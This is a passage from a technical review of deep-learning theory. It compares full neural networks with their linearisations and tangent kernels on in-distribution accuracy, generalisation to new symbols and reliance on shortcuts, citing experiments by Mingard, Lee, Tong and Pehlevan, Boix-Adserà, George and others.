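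Another commenter objected that neurons in real networks learn to detect things like curves and dogs' noses, while the tangent kernel leaves them unchanged, and that fixed features can't explain transfer between tasks. One of the authors replied that a prior that gave the same predictions as the network would be a useful account of generalisation even if it left out the features, and that the full network might just have a slightly better prior, which the tangent kernel approximates. St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that the contrast between learned and fixed features is partly a matter of definition, and propose a definition under which the features of infinitely wide lazy networks do evolve during training. In any case, the linearised network can stand in for the full one if their predictions match.

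### Trained networks and random networks

Wentworth's main evidence on that point came from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They studied how much stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, influences which solution a network reaches. One could draw random weights repeatedly and keep only the draws that fit every training label. If SGD finds the same functions with the same frequencies, the network's bias towards some functions over others was there before training.

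Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 labels is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process. In the infinite-width limit, a random network's outputs on any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and for squared loss there is a formula for conditioning that distribution on the training labels.

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd from even MNIST digits, using 10,000 images. They trained it with SGD a million times from different random weights and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images. Of about 10³⁰ possible labellings, a few tens accounted for 90% of the trained networks. The Gaussian process, also sampled a million times, concentrated on the same few. The two samples shared 913 labellings, which covered 97.70% of the trained networks and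 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. The average error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations between trained networks and Gaussian processes for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews.

This agreement is impressive, but the Gaussian process isn't the linearised network. Its kernel compares the last-layer features of a random network, so it corresponds to training only the output weights, as in a linear probe on an untrained network of infinite width. When Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison with the tangent kernel, the match was worse. Only 65.8% of the trained networks labelled the test images in a way that came up in ten million draws from the tangent-kernel model, though the model's average error, 1.69%, was still between the other two.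 Mingard and colleagues suggest that the worse match may be due to the tangent kernel's assumption of an infinitesimal learning rate. Their results therefore support Wentworth's hypothesis less directly than they support the Gaussian process.

The match also depends on the settings. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), a forerunner of this work, reports a significantly worse correlation when the Gaussian process used a smaller variance for the random weights.

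### The objection about test points

Mingard and colleagues define a function as a labelling of the training images and the 100 test images, all from the same collection. Two networks that agree on those images count as the same function even if they disagree on every other image. In the coin example, an agent that goes to the coin and an agent that goes to the end of the level would count as the same function if every test level had the coin at the end.

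A critic in an online exchange with Mingard didn't find it very surprising that the two distributions were similar, because the comparison used test points from the training distribution.

Mingard replied that this is unsurprising only if one already assumes that SGD contributes little to the inductive bias, the tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Mingard also pointed to other evidence that architecture is the main source of this bias. Bounds that depend only on the architecture predict well how modern image networks perform, and convolutional networks usually classify images better than fully connected ones trained with the same optimisers. Mingard suggested treating architecture as the default explanation in untested cases, but accepted that narrow networks, feature learning and very large models remained open questions. The critic agreed about the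 existing evidence but expected the match to fail on more complex problems, mostly because random-sampling models don't learn features.

I think Mingard is right about SGD, since there were 10³⁰ ways to label the test images and nothing forced the two methods to produce the same few. But the reply doesn't show that they would also agree after a distribution shift. We also can't infer from the importance of architecture whether a linearised network will do, because a full network and its linearisation have the same architecture. For example, with the same architecture and training data, the diagonal linear network with two features relied on different features depending on the scale of its initial weights. The sampling experiment would work just as well with 100 shifted images, and would be a much more relevant test.

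Mingard and colleagues also argue that the prior favours simple functions, so it might be possible to predict behaviour on new inputs by looking for the simplest rule. This would require a definition of simplicity that suits neural networks, because the parity function, which reports whether an input contains an odd number of ones, takes one line of code but is hard for a network to learn. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) examines later work by Mingard and others on small networks that compute Boolean functions. It accepts that their prior is biased towards simple functions but sees little use in treating it as a proxy for Solomonoff's universal prior, in which a program's probability falls exponentially with its length.

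*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the size of the weights is a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. This argument wouldn't carry over directly to a linearised network, because gradient descent there finds the solution closest to the initial weights, not the one closest to zero.

Even a correct measure of simplicity might not help much with the coin example, because "go to the end" may well be simpler than "go to the coin". *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that explanations based on simplicity assume that simpler solutions are better.

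### Accuracy in distribution

Several groups have compared the accuracy of full networks with that of their linearisations or tangent kernels, nearly always in distribution. Arora and colleagues found a way to compute the infinite-width kernel exactly for convolutional networks, including those with global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image. They compared this kernel with 1,024-channel networks on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation or batch normalisation. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

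| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

With pooling, the best kernel was about 6 points below the best network, a much smaller gap than many people expected, and 10 points above the previous best result for a fixed kernel. At shallow depths, the kernel beat the network, although the three-layer network without pooling never fully fitted its training data, so poor training may explain part of its deficit. Without pooling, extra depth raised the network's accuracy by more than 15 points but did not improve the kernel's.

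*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) added the finite linearisation to the comparison, also on CIFAR-10, using fully connected networks of width 2,048 and convolutional networks with 512 channels. These are the approximate accuracies for the standard way of scaling the weights, with a small learning rate and no other improvements.

| Architecture | Full network | Finite linearisation | Infinite-width kernel |
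|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 48% | 43% | 58% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 57% | 52% | 67% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80% | 70% | 77% |

The finite linearisation came last in every row, while the infinite-width kernel came first in two of the three. With a different scaling of the weights, the fully connected linearisation slightly outperformed its full network. The 70% for pooling is also misleading, because that linearised network hadn't reached 90% accuracy on its training images after more than ten million steps.

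Most of the kernel's lead over fully connected networks came from randomness in the initial weights. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 networks with different initial weights, the full networks, the finite linearisations and the kernel all reached about 58% accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that the linearised network can stand in for the full one, though the kernel matched the accuracy of an average over many networks, not of a single one. For convolutional networks with pooling, averaging raised the full networks' accuracy to about 84%, widening their lead over the kernel.

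Ordinary training choices can change the ranking too. Preprocessing the images to reduce correlations between pixels raised the pooling kernel's accuracy from 77% to 83%, within 1 or 2 points of the full network. A penalty on large weights and early stopping together raised a convolutional network without pooling from 61% to 76%, well above its kernel's accuracy. Lee and colleagues note that this penalty breaks the correspondence with the kernel, because it pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their initial values. They also found that the Gaussian-process kernel usually beat the tangent kernel, so adding the gradients of the earlier layers' weights didn't generally help.

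In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) varied the output scale α of otherwise unchanged networks over 11 orders of magnitude. Each training set had 10,000 images in two classes. Fully connected networks did better in the lazy regime on MNIST, handwritten letters, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. A convolutional network did better in the rich regime on CIFAR-10, and did best at an intermediate α on the clothing pictures. The data also mattered, since fully connected networks did slightly better in the rich regime when each MNIST digit was reduced to its ten main directions of variation.

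Geiger and colleagues also cite their related experiments with a convolutional network on MNIST, where the error fell as p^(−1/3) in the lazy regime and p^(−1/2) in the rich regime, where p is the number of training examples. At these rates, ten times as much data would divide the lazy network's error by 2.2 and the rich network's by 3.2, so a kernel that nearly matches the network on a small dataset could be much worse on a large one.

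In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2023) explain why learning features can hurt a fully connected network. In the rich regime, such a network tends to rely on few neurons, which makes its output less smooth. An image's class hardly changes when the image is slightly stretched or bent, so a smoother function fits better. They confirmed on standard image datasets that the lazy networks' outputs varied less under these deformations.

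They also worked out the effect for one-hidden-layer networks learning random functions on a sphere in d dimensions. The error falls as n^(−β) with n training examples, where

β = min(2d, 2ν)/(d − 1) for the tangent kernel, and β = min(d + 2, 2ν)/(d − 1) for rich training

and ν measures how smooth the target function is. For rough functions the second term in each bracket is the smaller one, and the two rates are equal. For very smooth functions in 11 dimensions, β is 2.2 for the kernel and 1.3 for rich training, so ten times as much data divides the error by about 160 in one case and 20 in the other. These targets vary equally in every direction. Petrini and colleagues note that rich training does much better when the target depends on only a few directions.

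Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that tasks had the same order of difficulty for linearised and full networks, but they traced one difference in accuracy to changes in the full network's kernel during training. They labelled CIFAR-10 images using the 400th eigenfunction of a ResNet18's initial tangent kernel. The full network reached 64.7% test accuracy and its linearisation 92.8%. A linear model trained with the full network's kernel from the end of training reached only 57.8%. That kernel had quickly aligned with the training labels, which made them faster to fit but led to overfitting. On their two-group version of CIFAR-10, the same kind of change improved test accuracy for some networks.

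### Newer evidence

Most of these comparisons used small images and architectures that were modest even at the time. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with their tangent kernels as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet and its kernel had similar errors up to about 10,000 examples. On staircase functions, which are sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ where each term builds on the one before, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's beyond about 1,000 examples.

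This is the kind of breakdown Mingard's critic had predicted, although the test points still came from the training distribution. Göring and colleagues also found that the amount of feature learning was a poor guide to how useful it was. A convolutional network's kernel changed about as much when it learned shuffled CIFAR-10 labels as when it learned the real ones. On staircase functions, the kernel change at first differed between real and shuffled labels, but multiplying the output by 100 removed this difference and left the test error largely the same. A large change in the kernel therefore doesn't prove that the linearisation would have generalised worse.

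*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* reports that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. Greater width may not bring attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input, any closer to that limit. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) studies a simplified form of attention and finds that the distance between the trained model and its tangent kernel grew as width increased. ("Linearized" here refers to the attention formula, not to a Taylor expansion in the weights.) If full transformers behave the same way, the wide-network theorems give little reason to expect their linearisations to match them on either familiar or unfamiliar inputs.

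## The view that learned features are needed for new kinds of input

Critics of the stand-in view think that a model with fixed features can't generalise far beyond its training data. The online post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* makes this argument (GP stands for Gaussian process). It defines feature learning as hidden neurons coming to detect something relevant to the task, such as a curve, an element of grammar or a cat. In the infinite-width kernel limit, no hidden neuron changes what it detects, so a car detector would have to be present in the random initial network. The author considers this extremely unlikely for any complex function.

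The output can change even though each neuron barely changes, because it sums the contributions of many neurons. Suppose the last hidden layer has N neurons, each with an output weight of about 1/√N, and training moves each neuron's activation by about 1/√N in whichever direction reduces the error. The output then moves by about N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1 at any width. With 10,000 neurons, each activation moves by only about 0.01.

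### The kernel limit and what it carries over

The post takes most of its argument from Yang and Hu's *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), which studies fully connected networks where the learning rate and the size of each layer's weights scale as powers of the width. Some scalings make training diverge or stall. For all the others, the paper proves that the infinite-width limit either changes the last-layer features or trains as a fixed kernel, but not both.

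The default scaling in common software leads to a kernel limit when the learning rate is low enough for stable training. Yang and Hu also give a scaling, the maximal update parametrisation, under which features keep changing however wide the network is. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the kernel-limit result to adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

Yang and Hu illustrated the difference with Word2Vec, an early method of learning a vector for each word from text. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random after training. In networks that learned features, the cities and states separated, and more clearly in wider networks. The infinite-width feature-learning network also did better than the kernel on word analogies and on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, with only a few labelled examples of each character. The post's author points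 out that the feature-learning limit is so hard to compute that the experiments used networks with very few layers or without nonlinearities.

The post's main example of what a kernel model can't do is transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task continues training on another, usually with less data. The regression formula shows what happens in the linearised network. If f₁ is the function it learned on the first task, and X and y are the inputs and labels of the second, then after the second round of training

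f₂(x) = f₁(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₁(X))

This is the earlier formula with f₁ in place of the untrained output. Training on the first task does not change the kernel K, so it affects later training only through the starting function.

Suppose the first task was to recognise animals, and f₁ gives a higher output to pictures with eyes. If the second task is to recognise machines, the linearised network's output stays the same for a picture with zero similarity to the new training examples, so eyes still raise the output when they should lower it. A full network could keep its eye detector and reverse the sign of the output weight. What the linearised network learned about eyes helps with the second task only if eyes relate to the output in the same way in both tasks.

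This argument is weaker for distribution shift than for transfer. Under the kinds of shift considered here, the correct labelling rule stays the same, so a core feature does relate to the output in the same way as before. What could still go wrong is that the fixed kernel finds no useful similarity between the new inputs and the training examples. (The argument also assumes random initial weights. At pretrained weights, the gradients already reflect learned features.)

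### The exchange with Wentworth

Wentworth, who had proposed that training searches the tangent space, objected in the comments that the author's explanation covered only a single gradient step. The author replied that the original proof by Jacot and colleagues holds for any number of steps. Wentworth accepted the proof but not the conclusion that kernel models can't learn features.

One reason was that a feature might be a weighted combination of neurons, which could change substantially even if no single neuron changes much. The author answered that most combinations don't change much either. In the example with 10,000 neurons, adding up the changes with weights of random sign and size 0.01 gives a total of about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel. The total reaches 1 only if each weight's sign matches the direction in which its neuron moved. The output is one such combination. The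 author conceded that a few others exist, but suspected that they were all built from the gradients of the output at particular inputs.

Wentworth also argued that transfer is possible with a fixed kernel, because a better starting point can speed up training and affects which solution training reaches when many fit the new data. The author then withdrew the claim that kernel models can't do transfer learning "at all" and said that they do the minimum possible. They added that even this could be harmful, since reversing the sign of the second task turns a helpful starting point into a bad one.

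Wentworth's remaining argument was that kernel models seemed to match neural networks on the tasks people had tried. If so, features would have nothing to do with good performance on the original task, and transfer learning would work for some unrelated reason. Wentworth thought it more likely that people were misinterpreting the proofs.

The author replied by citing a study that compared finite networks with the solutions given by their own tangent kernels. The kernel solution was 0.5% less accurate on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR-10 and 18% on a subset of ImageNet. Widening the networks narrowed the gap but did not close it. Wentworth called this a moderate update towards the author's view. A study of transfer that Wentworth had cited turned out to use the kernel of a network that had already been trained normally.

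By the end, the two agreed on the mathematics and were closer on the evidence, but Wentworth had shifted his view because of gaps measured in-distribution. He had asked for someone to look inside a kernel model for the features that researchers find in ordinary networks. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) did a related analysis of trained networks, including a small language model, Gemma-3-270M, and found that the leading eigenvectors of their tangent kernels lined up with known or interpretable features. This supports using the tangent kernel to find features after training, but the dispute is about the kernel at random initial weights.

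In another thread, the author questioned whether the kernel gives a true simplicity prior, which would require every probable function to be simple and every simple function to be reasonably probable. The author argued that Mingard and colleagues had proved only the first condition. Without the second, a kernel could favour simple functions in general and still need a huge number of examples to learn one particular simple rule. Judging whether two things are the same is a good test, because the rule is about as simple as a rule can be and applies to inputs absent from the training data.

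### Judging whether two new symbols are the same

Tong and Pehlevan trained two-layer ReLU networks on a same-different task, in which the network judges whether two symbols are the same. The training list contains L symbols, each a vector of d numbers, and the network receives two symbols joined end to end. Half the training pairs repeat one symbol and half contain two different symbols. They varied the richness γ from 0.00001, which is nearly lazy, to 1, which corresponds to the maximal update parametrisation.

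They first built a solution by hand. A hidden neuron's incoming weights have two halves, one for each symbol. The halves are parallel if they are equal, (v; v), and antiparallel if they are opposite, (v; −v). Take a parallel neuron and its mirror image, (−v; −v), each with output weight 1. Their ReLUs add up to |v · (z₁ + z₂)|, where z₁ and z₂ are the two symbols. An antiparallel neuron and its mirror image, each with output weight −ρ, contribute −ρ|v · (z₁ − z₂)|. Altogether,

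f = |v · (z₁ + z₂)| − ρ |v · (z₁ − z₂)|

and the network answers "same" if f is positive. When z₁ equals z₂, the second term is zero and the answer is always right. When they differ, the two absolute values are independent random numbers with the same distribution, so f is negative with probability (2/π) arctan ρ. That comes to 50% for ρ = 1 and 94% for ρ = 10. The solution therefore needs larger output weights on the antiparallel neurons.

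Rich training produced this structure. Tong and Pehlevan proved that, in a simplified version of the problem with squared activations instead of ReLUs and very many symbols, the weights that best separate the two classes have exactly parallel or antiparallel halves. This is because, if a neuron's halves are v₁ and v₂, its average squared input is 2 v₁ · v₂ / d higher over same pairs than over different pairs. For weights of fixed total length, this difference is largest when v₁ = v₂ and most negative when v₁ = −v₂.

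A less rigorous argument for ReLU networks treats training as a set of random walks. When a neuron has a positive output weight, each pair of identical symbols that activates it adds the symbol to both halves of its weights, so the halves grow alike. When the output weight is negative, these pairs subtract the symbol from both halves until the halves' contributions cancel, which makes the halves opposite.

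From this they derived an approximate test accuracy for rich training with three or more symbols:

accuracy ≈ ½ + ½ Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The first ½ comes from the "same" pairs, which the network always gets right, and the rest comes from the "different" pairs. With L = 3, the square root is 0.90 and Φ is 0.82, so the predicted accuracy is about 0.91. With L = 5, they are 1.64 and 0.95, which gives about 0.97. The number of dimensions d doesn't appear in the formula.

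The 13 comes from setting the ratio ρ to 1.5. A rough calculation suggested a ratio of 2, which would predict an accuracy of 0.96 for L = 3, but the measured ratio was 1.56 in simulations with 32 symbols. With a single direction v, a ratio of 1.56 would identify only 64% of different pairs. A trained network has many neurons with different directions, which keeps each of the two sums close to its average, so a modest ratio is enough. Accuracy rises with L because more training symbols give more independent directions. With two symbols, the ratio was about 1 and the predicted accuracy is 0.75. The formula is partly fitted, but it closely matched the accuracy of the rich networks in simulations.

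### What the lazy networks did

A lazy network can't form parallel and antiparallel weights, but it can use a weaker statistical cue. If the two symbols in a new pair match, the pair's squared overlap with a matching training pair is on average twice its squared overlap with a non-matching one. The kernel's value is therefore slightly higher on average for matching training pairs, by an amount proportional to 1/d. Summed over P independent training pairs, this signal grows as P/d while the random variation grows as √P, so the signal is clear only when P is much larger than d².

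Tong and Pehlevan used this to derive an upper bound of order exp(−L/d²) on the lazy network's test error. When d doubles, the number of symbols, L, has to quadruple to keep the bound constant. But this doesn't prove that lazy networks need about d² symbols, because the true error could be far below the bound. The proof also uses coefficients chosen by hand, so it shows that a good kernel solution exists, but not that gradient descent finds it.

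The evidence that lazy networks need this many symbols comes from simulations, in which the number required for high accuracy grew with d at a rate consistent with d², often reaching hundreds or thousands. Rich networks did equally well at every d, and networks of intermediate richness fell in between. For each network, Tong and Pehlevan reported the best test accuracy at any point in training. This probably inflates all the scores a little, but it means poor stopping times don't explain the lazy networks' results.

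They also added noise to the symbols, so that two copies of the same symbol were no longer identical. Given enough training symbols, the rich networks matched the best accuracy possible for a model built with the process that generates new symbols. The lazier networks levelled off at a lower accuracy. At higher noise, though, they tended to be more accurate than an ideal model built on the assumption that every symbol comes from the training list, so they hadn't merely memorised that list.

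### Three image tasks

Tong and Pehlevan then repeated the comparison on images, using the same kind of two-layer network. In the first task, PSVRT, each image contains two blocks of random black and white pixels, and the network has to classify the blocks as matching or different. The test patterns were not in the training set. Richer networks needed far fewer training patterns, and the rich network kept perfect accuracy on larger images while the lazier ones got worse.

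The second task used pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares, and counted two shapes as the same if one was a rotation of the other. The dataset has only 18 pentominoes, some of which were held out for testing. Richer networks again learned from fewer shapes. As the images got larger, the rich network's accuracy fell somewhat, while the lazy networks' accuracy fell much faster.

The third and most realistic task was to classify whether two photographs from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, belonged to the same class. The test classes were all new. Richer networks tended to do better with few training classes, except that the richest, with γ = 1, did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that it overfitted the limited number of images and classes. An intermediate level of richness was best here, as *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* also found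 for some tasks.

In the main CIFAR-100 experiment, the two-layer network received intermediate features from VGG-19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet and then kept fixed, rather than raw pixels. Even the laziest network therefore used learned features, so the experiment doesn't compare learned features with random ones. Richness made little difference when the features came from early or late VGG-19 layers.

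These experiments are good evidence that feature learning can greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs before it handles new symbols. Similarly, in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), only rich networks generalised to a part of the input space held out of training. But Tong and Pehlevan trained only fully connected networks, whose lazy kernels had no built-in way to compare one half of the input with the other.

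### A fixed kernel that recognises new symbols

Networks with a different architecture can do much better with fixed features. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) studied tasks defined by templates, which are strings with placeholders. In the simplest task, the template αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1, where α and β stand for any two different symbols. Training examples might include AA, BB and AB, and test pairs CC and CD. Other templates describe short programs, with new variable names in the test set.

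They proved that a fully connected network fails on such tasks if the input is one-hot, meaning that each symbol in each position has its own input, which is 1 if the symbol is there and 0 otherwise. The inputs for C and D are always 0 in training. The random initial weights attached to these inputs are interchangeable, and training gives no information that distinguishes them. Averaged over initial weights, the trained network's output is therefore the same for CC as for CD. Since the correct labels are +1 and −1, the expected squared error on at least one of the two pairs is 1 or more, no better than always answering 0.

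This holds for any amount of training data, with ordinary gradient descent or Adam, and in both the lazy and rich regimes. So feature learning is not enough to generalise to new symbols. The rich networks in the same-different experiments succeeded because their symbols were random vectors rather than one-hot vectors. A new random vector overlaps slightly with every training symbol, and these overlaps match when both halves of the input are the same, whereas a new one-hot vector does not overlap with any training symbol.

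Transformers do generalise to new symbols, and the proof uses fixed features. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained only the last layer of a one-layer transformer and left all its other weights at their random initial values. In the limit of infinite width, this is kernel regression with a fixed kernel. Like a linear probe, this model is even more restricted than the full linearisation.

To see why it works, consider the kernel value between two pairs that have no symbols in common. If the kernel treats all symbols alike, this value depends only on the two templates. Write K₊₊ for the value between two same pairs, K₊₋ for a same pair and a different pair, and K₋₋ for two different pairs. With many varied training examples, the kernel's output is approximately

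- aK₊₊ + bK₊₋ for a new same pair
- aK₊₋ + bK₋₋ for a new different pair

where a and b are the total coefficients on the same and different training pairs. Training can set these outputs to +1 and −1 as long as the 2 × 2 table of kernel values is invertible. In a fully connected network with one-hot inputs, the kernel depends only on how many positions of the two inputs hold the same symbol. That number is zero in all three cases, so the three values are equal and the two outputs are always the same.

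Attention compares the symbols within an input, so the transformer's kernel depends on which positions match each other. AA and BB have the same pattern of matches though they share no symbols. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that this makes the table invertible for almost all settings of their model, and for any finite set of templates that don't overlap. The error on new symbols is at most a constant times √(1/n) + √(1/ρ), up to a factor that depends on the desired confidence, where n is the number of training examples and ρ measures how varied their symbols are (unrelated to the ratio of output weights above). The theorem is for a cosine activation function, though they expect most other activation functions to work too.

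The condition on the table applies to any kernel that treats all symbols alike, including the tangent kernel of most standard architectures at random weights. So a lazy model with a suitable architecture can learn a rule that applies to symbols it has never seen. This contradicts the strong version of the view, which holds that a new kind of input always requires learned features.

The evidence still supports a weaker version of this view, that learned features make it easier to generalise to new kinds of input. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained only the last layer of a real transformer, it generalised to new symbols but needed more examples and more passes through the data than when they trained every layer. They say they don't know why. Increasing the initial scale of the attention weights helped, perhaps because attention then responds more strongly to matching symbols.

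Some of the advantage of full training can be built into the architecture. Boix-Adserà and colleagues added one trainable number to each attention head to make it easier for the head to compare symbols directly, which cut the training data needed by about a factor of ten on several tasks. Architecture also limits transformers when the task is to output the new symbol itself, such as answering D when given D. Their analysis of the start of training shows that the loss on new symbols stops improving as the symbol vectors get longer. A different change, which also adds a number to each head, fixes this.

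### How much the features change and how useful they are

If a fixed kernel can contain the right features and a rich network can learn the wrong ones, the amount of feature learning won't reliably predict generalisation. Göring and colleagues found this for changes in the tangent kernel, and reached much the same conclusion about two other measures of how strongly a network learns features.

One measure counts how many of the last layer's leading features are needed to account for 95% of the trained function, so a low count means the network relies on a few strong features. The results were similar for real labels and for shuffled ones, which contain no pattern that generalises, both for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for a fully connected network on staircase functions.

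The other measure estimates how much each feature has its own direction in the network rather than sharing one with other features. On staircase functions with 20,000 examples, the network trained on real labels had a test loss of 0.0000002, compared with 6.4 for the network trained on shuffled labels. Yet in the last layer, the network trained on shuffled labels was the one that appeared to have singled out a few features. The first layer was a better indicator, since a few strong features appeared there only with real labels. But interpreting that pattern requires knowing which inputs matter, and the measure also changes with the output scale.

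These results fit the same-different experiments better than the rule that richer training is better. On random symbols, rich training worked because it produced parallel and antiparallel weights, which suit that task. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was worst with the most feature learning. Göring and colleagues note that a network can generalise well with little change in its features if its initial kernel already contains useful ones, as the transformer's does for matching symbols. All their tests were in distribution, where a shortcut can be just as useful as a core feature.

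## The view that feature learning makes networks depend more on shortcuts

If a shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, feature learning may strengthen the shortcut first. Most training examples fit the shortcut, and the exceptions, such as ducks on grass, have little influence until later in training. On this view, a full network should do worse than its linearisation after a shift that makes the shortcut unreliable.

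The main evidence comes from George and colleagues, who trained nearly linear and ordinary versions of the same networks on two shortcut tasks. Most other research on shortcuts covers either fixed kernels or full networks, without comparing the two.

### CelebA and Waterbirds

George and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on 20,000 portraits from CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for blond hair. They trained it three times from the same initial weights, with the output scale α set to 1 for ordinary training, 100 for nearly linear training and 0.5 to make the features change more than usual. The test set had 180 portraits each of blond men, blond women, other men and other women, so gender gave no information about hair colour.

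They did the same for Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut. This dataset has only 4,795 training photographs, so they started from a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer. They again scored the networks on equal numbers of photographs from each combination of bird and background.

Early in training, the near-linear run was more accurate on the balanced, out-of-distribution test data in both tasks. Later the three runs reached similar accuracy, with the non-linear runs slightly ahead on Waterbirds.

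Because the full networks train faster, George and colleagues also compared accuracy on the exceptions at points where the runs were equally accurate on the images that fit the shortcut. The near-linear run again did better on the exceptions in the first part of training, on both training and test images.

They also checked whether the learning rate could explain such differences, since a large α comes with a much smaller learning rate. At α = 1, networks trained with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 followed nearly the same path, at least early in training. This check used a different task, CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, so it is only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

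The full network's preference for easy examples was an advantage when George and colleagues gave 15% of the training images random labels. The full network learned most of the correct labels before it began to memorise the wrong ones, while the near-linear network learned both kinds together for much of training. The full network also reached a lower test loss. A mislabelled image and a duck on grass both contradict the pattern that most of the data follow, so a training method that postpones exceptions will postpone both, which helps only if the exceptions are mistakes.

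### A model with an exact solution

George and colleagues explain the difference using a model that is linear in its input but quadratic in its weights. They split the training inputs into modes, which are perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary independently. The model has one coefficient for each mode, θ = ½w², where w is a trainable weight.

Two numbers describe each mode. The first, μ, measures how much the inputs vary along it, and is the sum of their squared positions in that direction. The second, c, measures how well the mode predicts the label, and is the sum of each position times its label. With squared loss and very small gradient steps, θ changes at the rate

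- 2θ (c − μθ) in rich training
- 2θ₀ (c − μθ) in lazy training

where θ₀ is the starting value of θ. The rates differ only in the first factor, which grows along with θ in rich training and stays fixed in lazy training.

In rich training, while θ is small, μθ is negligible and θ grows roughly as e^(2ct), so the speed depends on c, the mode's correlation with the label. In lazy training, the distance from the final value shrinks as e^(−2μθ₀t), so the speed depends on the input variance μ and the initial weights, not on the labels.

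This can reverse the order in which the model learns the modes. Suppose one mode has μ = 4 and c = 1, another has μ = 1 and c = 4, and both start at the same θ₀. Lazy training learns the first mode four times as fast as the second, while rich training learns the second about four times as fast as the first. So rich training doesn't always favour the most prominent feature in the input, and it may learn the core feature first if that feature has the higher total correlation with the label.

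To model a shortcut, George and colleagues label each example +1 or −1 and give each input three parts: a shortcut that has the wrong sign on the exceptions, a smaller core feature whose sign is always right, and noise unique to that example. For instance, with 100 training examples, 10 of them exceptions, a shortcut of size 1, a core feature of size 0.7 and noise of size 3, only two modes correlate with the labels. The first combines both features, with more weight on the shortcut. The second adds weight to the core feature and subtracts some from the shortcut.

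The table shows each model when it has learned 99% of the first mode, with every θ starting at 0.001. The last two rows are outputs on a new exception whose correct label is +1.

| | Lazy | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the second mode learned | 50% | 1% |
| Output on a new exception | 0.07 | −0.32 |
| Output on the same exception after full training | 0.47 | 0.47 |

At this point the lazy model classifies the exception correctly, though only just, and the rich model gets it wrong. They differ because each coefficient in rich training grows in proportion to its own size, so the slower one stays close to zero for a long time. The ratio of the modes' speeds doesn't explain the difference, since the first mode is 6.6 times as fast as the second in lazy training and only 5.4 times as fast in rich training. George and colleagues prove that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, the rich model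 finishes learning each mode before the next one has visibly begun.

Both models end at θ = c/μ for every mode, so they make the same predictions after full training. The quadratic model can therefore explain a difference at equal progress or under early stopping, but not one at the end of training. This fits the CelebA and Waterbirds runs, which differed mainly in the first phase. In the diagonal linear network with two features, the scale of the initial weights did change the final solution, because each weight belonged to an input feature rather than to a mode of the training data, as it does here.

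George and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer networks on the same artificial data and saw similar curves. The early difference could matter because people often stop training once accuracy on a validation set levels off. If exceptions are as rare in that set as in the training set, accuracy on it depends little on how well the network handles them.

### Shortcuts in a fixed kernel

A network can rely on shortcuts without learning any features. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data with two features and made the shortcut more available by making it larger. They measured bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically optimal classifier, so using a shortcut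 as much as the data justify doesn't count as bias.

Networks without nonlinearities showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh neurons was enough to produce it. When the shortcut was much larger than the core feature, networks could prefer the shortcut even if it was less reliable. Hermann and colleagues also tested a ResNet18 on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape predicted the label. The network also relied too much on the larger shape.

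Hermann and colleagues then analysed the tangent kernel of wide two-layer networks, and proved that the bias towards more available features is absent in linear networks but present in ReLU networks. The proof assumes a small spread within each class and uses a polynomial approximation to the ReLU kernel. Since this kernel is fixed, feature learning can't be the only source of shortcut bias. It might still make the bias worse, but they didn't compare the trained networks with their linearisations.

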